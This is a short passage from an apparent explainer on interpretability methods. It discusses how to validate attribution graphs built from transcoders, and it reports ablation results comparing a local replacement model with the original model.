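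The graph should also work for cities that weren't used to build its groups. With only the city and state changed, the same groups should predict what happens on those prompts, and the replacement model should answer them correctly without error nodes. A second dictionary for the same model, preferably an ordinary transcoder that can't skip layers so easily, should contain the same intermediate step. Its latents may differ, since Méloux and colleagues found that even a small network can have many valid circuits, but both accounts should predict the same effects when someone changes the model.

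On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each latent in turn and compared the effects on later latents with the influence that the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, though some of these were direct effects that the method nearly guarantees. They then made the same changes in the original model and in the local replacement, and compared the downstream effects. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but they diverged over further layers, especially in size. The largest dictionaries matched the original model slightly less well than smaller ones, even though they reconstructed the activations better.
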